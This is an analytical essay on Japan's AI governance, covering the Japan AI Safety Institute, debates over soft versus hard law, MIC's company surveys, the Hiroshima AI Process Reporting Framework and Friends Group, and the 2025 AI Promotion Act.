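The work of the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) relates more closely to severe risks. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio announced the institute in December 2023, a month after the UK and the United States announced theirs, and the government set it up on 14 February 2024. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI. MIC lists its tasks as developing standards and guidance, researching ways to evaluate AI safety, studying technologies and cases, and working with its foreign counterparts.

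Japan AISI's best-known products are two guides, both at version 1.10 by the time of the 2026 guidelines. One covers what to look at when evaluating the safety of an AI system, and the other explains how to do red teaming. According to MIC and METI, it has also released a software tool for evaluations and compared the guidelines with the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, so that a company following one can see how much of the other it has covered.

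These tasks do not make Japan AISI a regulator. It cannot fine companies, delay releases or require developers to submit models for testing. Developers can also skip the tests in the red-teaming guide. The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, cannot block a release either. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them.

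Japan AISI also helped write policy in 2026. A MIC chart from March 2026 shows it working alongside METI to update the guidelines, with the consultancy PwC as a contractor. This gives an institute with expertise in AI testing some influence over the guidance companies read on the subject.

### The argument over soft law and hard law

The best argument for soft law is speed. Japan published four versions of its guidelines in less than two years and added a definition of AI agents as companies were starting to use them. The EU has been discussing AI regulation since 2020, but its rules for high-risk systems have been postponed until the end of 2027 at the earliest. The postponement supports the Japanese view that detailed law has trouble keeping up with AI, though it doesn't prove that the rules are bad.

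Japan's laws on privacy, copyright and discrimination still apply to AI under soft law, and Ichikawa notes that the government changes the law for particular sectors when the danger is clear. Legal reforms allowed driverless vehicles on public roads in 2020, and officials have worked on rules for AI in finance and medicine. A regulator who knows cars may well write better rules for self-driving cars than one who must cover every kind of AI. Soft law also spares small companies the cost of documents that add little safety.

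But all this depends on companies following the guidelines voluntarily. Ichikawa, who thinks soft law may work in Japan, concedes that guidelines often don't reach small and medium-sized companies and that malicious actors will ignore them.

In MIC's October 2024 survey of 80 companies, 79% knew of the guidelines but only 40% had used them, and 9% had used the accompanying checklists and worksheets. In its survey of October and November 2025, which had 120 responses from 112 companies, 81% knew of the guidelines and 46% had used them.

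These figures probably overstate use of the guidelines across Japanese business as a whole. For the first survey, MIC chose three industry associations that it had ties with and that had many members working with AI. For the second it added two more, one of them the AI Governance Association, whose members presumably care about this subject more than most. Adding these associations could by itself account for the rise from 40% to 46%. The surveys also define "use" broadly enough to include consulting the guidelines while writing an internal policy. They don't measure whether companies' AI became safer or fairer.

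Companies also pay more attention to some principles than others. When respondents were asked in 2025 to pick up to five priorities, 67 chose security and 59 chose measures against disinformation, but only 11 chose bias in AI models. Security failures hurt the company, while bias in hiring mostly hurts applicants. If companies put their own losses first, voluntary guidelines will work worst for the people least able to complain.

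Many of the complaints in the 2024 survey were about the text of the guidelines. Companies found it abstract and long, and one respondent had started reading and given up. Others couldn't tell whether a particular system met the guidelines, or doubted that a small company could work out what to do. The ministries responded with a short handbook for beginners and a chatbot that helps readers find the right passage. MIC budgets 40 million yen a year for research on revising and promoting the guidelines, compared with 300 million yen for international work on data flows, internet governance and the Hiroshima AI Process.

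Some software vendors complained that customers were treating the guidelines as rules and demanding strict compliance, which suggests a kind of enforcement that the ministries had not planned. Like contracts that refer to the Code of Conduct, this pressure helps the companies that buy AI more than the job applicants they screen with it.

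## The 2025 and 2026 editions: company reports, the Friends Group and an AI law

In the 2025 edition, MIC's main worry about AI is that Japan develops and uses too little of it. *New Challenges Accompanying the Advancement of AI* (2025), the edition's section on AI policy, describes the country as "lagging behind the world's advanced AI countries" in technology, industry and use. The ministry warns that Japan could fall behind in the economic and social changes AI will bring, and gives economic security as a further reason to catch up. It still wants rules to deal with the risks, but the rules must now leave room for innovation and be accompanied by support for it.

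MIC relies on two rankings. Stanford University placed Japan ninth for AI "vibrancy" in 2023, and MIC's *Trends in Explosive AI Progress* (2025) adds that Japan ranks around 11th or 12th in AIRankings, which rates countries' AI research. These positions are low for one of the world's largest economies, but they only weakly support light regulation. MIC attributes the American lead to money, data and skilled people, and China's to large platform companies that can pay for development. It doesn't blame regulation, which is an unlikely cause because Japan had no AI law in 2023. A light law avoids adding an obstacle, but it doesn't address the disadvantages MIC identifies.

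Governance gets little space. The section is two pages long, with one sentence on Japan's new AI law and two on the Hiroshima AI Process. It doesn't update the 2024 edition's comparison with the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and it doesn't mention the EU at all, although the EU's first bans on certain AI uses had taken effect that February.

In a December 2025 briefing, MIC officials described a similar change abroad, writing that the Paris AI summit in February had given the impression of a shift from "safety" to "opportunity", meaning innovation, research and investment.

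### The Reporting Framework

The second part of the 2025 edition has a longer account of the Hiroshima AI Process. Most of the new material concerns the Reporting Framework, the public questionnaire on the Code of Conduct. According to MIC's *Promotion of international strategies for ICT* (2025), the G7 ministers agreed in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, to develop the framework, and the G7 countries settled the final questions that December. The OECD opened the framework in February 2025 and published the first 19 reports in April, seven of them from Japanese companies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) also mentions a trial, which MIC omits, held in the summer of 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries.

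The original form has 39 questions, some with yes-or-no answers and others with room for free text. They fall into seven areas:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and information security
3. public reporting on advanced AI systems
4. company governance and the handling of incidents
5. ways to mark AI content and trace its origin
6. research and investment in safety
7. benefits for people and the world

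An organisation can take part if its country belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or has declared that it follows the OECD AI Principles. It must answer every question and attest that the answers are accurate. The OECD publishes everything it submits, and the organisation must report again at least once a year.

OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance" of a report, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. Because it does not verify reports, it depends on others to discover these problems. MIC's December briefing goes too far in describing the framework as a way to oversee companies' compliance.

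### Two answers to one question

The first question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* requires a company to explain how it defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks", a term the Code does not define. The OECD links the question to the Code's first action, on finding and reducing risks, and to three other actions.

The Japanese telecoms group NTT (2025) answered that it uses a common checklist and sorts risks into three levels: unacceptable (which it prohibits), high and limited. Anthropic (2025), the American developer of the Claude models, wrote one sentence referring readers to the risk section of its Transparency Hub, a website where it publishes safety documents.

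Neither answer is much use on its own. NTT names its levels but doesn't explain which uses belong in each. Anthropic's website may well contain far more detail, but readers have to look for it there, and the company can change the site after filing its report. If tests showed that a new model gave useful advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, readers couldn't tell from these two answers whether NTT would class the model as unacceptable or high-risk, or how Anthropic would respond.

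### What the first reports contain

Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises their findings:

- Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. The G7 had left such thresholds out of the Code, so companies chose their own.
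- Larger technology firms pay more attention to risks for society as a whole and have more advanced ways of evaluating them.
- Companies with products for consumers publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts.
- Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but few use watermarks or similar technical methods.

All of this comes from what companies wrote about themselves, and the OECD, which runs the framework, has an interest in its success. Outside commentary is less enthusiastic. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) writes that the reports vary widely, which he attributes partly to the unstructured form. He also notes how often companies mention EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. NTT's three levels resemble the categories of the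 EU AI Act. If Hersey is right, some of the good practice in these voluntary reports results from a binding European law.

The reports also differ in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), lists 10 pages for the Japanese company ABEJA, 18 for Hitachi and 23 for Amazon. Some of this variation is reasonable, since ABEJA is a medium-sized firm, but it makes the reports harder to compare.

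Comparison is central to the case for the framework. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) lists the aims as transparency, comparability and the spread of good practice. Business at OECD represents companies at the OECD. On this view, the framework can work without anyone verifying each report, because a customer can compare two suppliers, an engineer can copy a competitor's testing method, and a journalist can hold a company to what it wrote.

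Some evidence suggests that reporting changes companies, though it comes from the companies themselves. Several told the OECD that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. Better coordination is useful, but it doesn't show that a company's models became safer.

The evidence is worse on comparability, which the OECD concedes is sometimes limited. Participants "strongly object" to any ranking of the reports because it could penalise honesty. A company that admits a weakness would indeed rank below one that hides it, mainly because nobody checks the reports. Independent checks of the kind Murai Jun suggested in Kyoto in 2023 would make it riskier to hide a weakness. For now, a careless company has little to fear from either a ranking or an inspection. Still, even CAIDP, which wants binding law, calls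 the reports a meaningful step towards accountability.

### The 2026 revision

CAIDP counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026. Later that month, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris, mainly to attract smaller companies. The new form is more structured, takes account of AI agents and has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use).

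In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the question on classifying risks has checkboxes, including one for keeping an internal classification. NTT and Anthropic could probably both tick that box. Their answers would then be easier to compare, but readers would learn even less about how the two companies differ unless the companies also explained their answers in free text.

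By 30 November, the OECD's website had 60 reports from 44 organisations, and 35 of the reports were from 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had each reported twice. The website had no reports from Meta or any Chinese developer. Many of the other organisations have little to do with the "most advanced AI systems" for which the G7 wrote the Code. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

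Ten of the 19 organisations that joined in 2026 are French, and France chaired the G7 that year. Japan, which started the process, supplied seven of the first 19. These numbers seem to reflect governments recruiting companies at home more than public pressure on companies to report.

Keeping companies in the framework is also difficult. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had not filed another report by the end of November 2026, more than a year later. Those three were among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to use the new form, but fewer than half of the organisations that made the pledge had filed a report six months later. The OECD may delist organisations that miss the yearly deadline, but it was still displaying the old reports.

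According to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities*, the G7 ministers welcomed the new version in 2026, and France was to begin talks on making different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare.

### The Friends Group

The Friends Group brings governments outside the G7 into the Hiroshima AI Process, and the G7 members also belong to it. Prime Minister Kishida announced the group at an OECD meeting in May 2024, when it had 49 member countries and regions. Fortune (2024) reported that he did not name them. He said they would work on implementing the principles and the Code.

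Membership of the Friends Group has grown steadily. MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) lists 57 countries and the EU in October 2025, after Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt had joined. Switzerland brought the total to 59 in November, and by March 2026 the total had reached 66. Members include India, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, so the group extends well beyond the rich countries that negotiated the Code.

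Attendance at the Friends Group's in-person meetings has not kept up with its membership. About 40 countries came to the first meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025, when the group had 55 members. At the second, in March 2026, 34 of the 66 members attended, nine of them represented by ministers, according to MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

At the first meeting, Japan also launched a Partners' Community for companies, international organisations and civil society groups. It began with 16 members, including Google, OpenAI and the World Bank, and had 38 by March 2026. The partners are supposed to help governments understand the process and to encourage developers to file reports. MIC states that they take on no obligations, financial or otherwise.

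Countries commit themselves to little more. MIC's *Supporters* page calls the group a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the Hiroshima AI Process. MIC lists no duty to pass a law, adopt the Code or make domestic companies report. The EU and Japan can both belong without changing anything. The group's 66 members are therefore evidence of diplomatic support, but they don't show that 66 governments apply the Hiroshima principles.

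The main result of the second meeting was an action plan for the following year. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divides the plan's voluntary work into AI governance and the use of AI. Only four member countries (Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt) have ministries or agencies listed as leading projects. International organisations, companies and non-profits lead most of the rest, and some of their entries describe existing work. Autodesk, for example, lists the 40 or more "transparency cards" it has published about AI features in its products.

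A few projects are more substantial. Singapore and MIC plan to compare the Code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. The comparison would help interoperability, because a company in Jakarta could see which parts of the Code it already satisfies by following the ASEAN guide. The World Bank and MIC are setting up courses for officials and others from member countries. SaferAI, a European non-profit, proposed a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced AI, one of the few items in the plan about severe harm.

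### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. In its outline of the law, which MIC reprints in the 2026 edition, the government gives two reasons for it: Japan is behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people are anxious about the technology. The first reason, which also appears in the 2025 edition, shaped the Act's purpose, which is to promote AI research, development and use to improve people's lives and the economy. The Act's basic principles include stronger research, internationally competitive industries, transparency and a leading role for Japan in international cooperation.

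Most of the Act concerns what the government must do. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters, headed by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and requires the government to draw up a Basic Plan for AI. The government must also support research and training, issue guidelines in line with international norms, and gather information on AI. When AI has infringed people's rights or interests, the government must analyse the case and consider countermeasures. It can also carry out investigations and give companies guidance and advice.

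Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the outline lists no fines, bans or licences to enforce it. The government presents the Act as an addition to criminal law and industry-specific laws, which still carry their own penalties.

In the earlier example of recruiters who approve low scores for women without checking them, the Act allows the government to investigate the case and advise the company to correct its system. This gives officials a new legal basis for looking into harm that no single applicant could prove. But if the company ignores the advice, any penalty still has to come from another law, and the rejected applicant gains none of the rights that the EU AI Act will give applicants in Europe.

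The Act is formally hard law, since parliament passed it and it binds the government, but for companies it works much like soft law. It has a review clause, so a later government could propose penalties if advice proves too weak.

The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan in December 2025. Its stated goal is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The plan has four lines of policy: using AI, creating it, making it more trustworthy, and adapting work and society to it. The third includes governance, a stronger Japan AISI, and cooperation with ASEAN and other developing countries.

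The government issued guidelines under Article 13 of the Act in the same month. A Cabinet Office summary lists ten elements of responsible AI, which cover the same subjects as the ten common principles in the AI Guidelines for Business. The Article 13 guidelines are for companies, research institutions, and national and local government. Unlike the business guidelines, they are also for private individuals, who should learn about AI and use it responsibly. The government describes all of this as voluntary.

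### How the 2026 edition tells the story

MIC devoted the entire special feature of the 2026 edition to AI, but its section on AI governance in Japan is again only two pages long. MIC notes that Japan relied on soft law before the Act. The existing guidelines continue alongside the Act and give more specific advice for each field. A chart lists 17 of them, on subjects including schools, medical data, farming contracts and safety at industrial plants.

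MIC presents the Act as confirming Japan's earlier policy and giving it a legal basis. That is largely fair, since the Act adds little to companies' obligations. But MIC doesn't explain why, if guidelines were working well, Japan needed a law that includes powers to investigate. The government's outline comes closer to an answer when it mentions public anxiety and the need to go beyond existing laws in dealing with risks.

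In the feature's closing pages, MIC reprints the ten principles for business and the Guiding Principles for all AI actors. It then argues that trustworthy AI needs people who can trust it appropriately, neither too much nor too little. This advice is sensible for someone using a chatbot but less helpful to people whom software assesses without their knowledge.

The ministry took less care with its figures on the Hiroshima AI Process. In the 2026 section on international strategy, MIC added the Partners' Community, a G7 toolkit to help small companies adopt AI, and version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business. But the section repeats the 2025 figures of 19 reporting organisations and 49 members of the Friends Group, which were the starting numbers in April 2025 and May 2024 respectively. MIC itself had counted 24 reporting organisations in a December 2025 briefing and 66 members in a March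 2026 announcement, so the section understates the size of the ministry's own project. It also omits version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework, which the OECD launched a month before the pages went to press. Much of the passage repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, so MIC probably carried the old numbers over.
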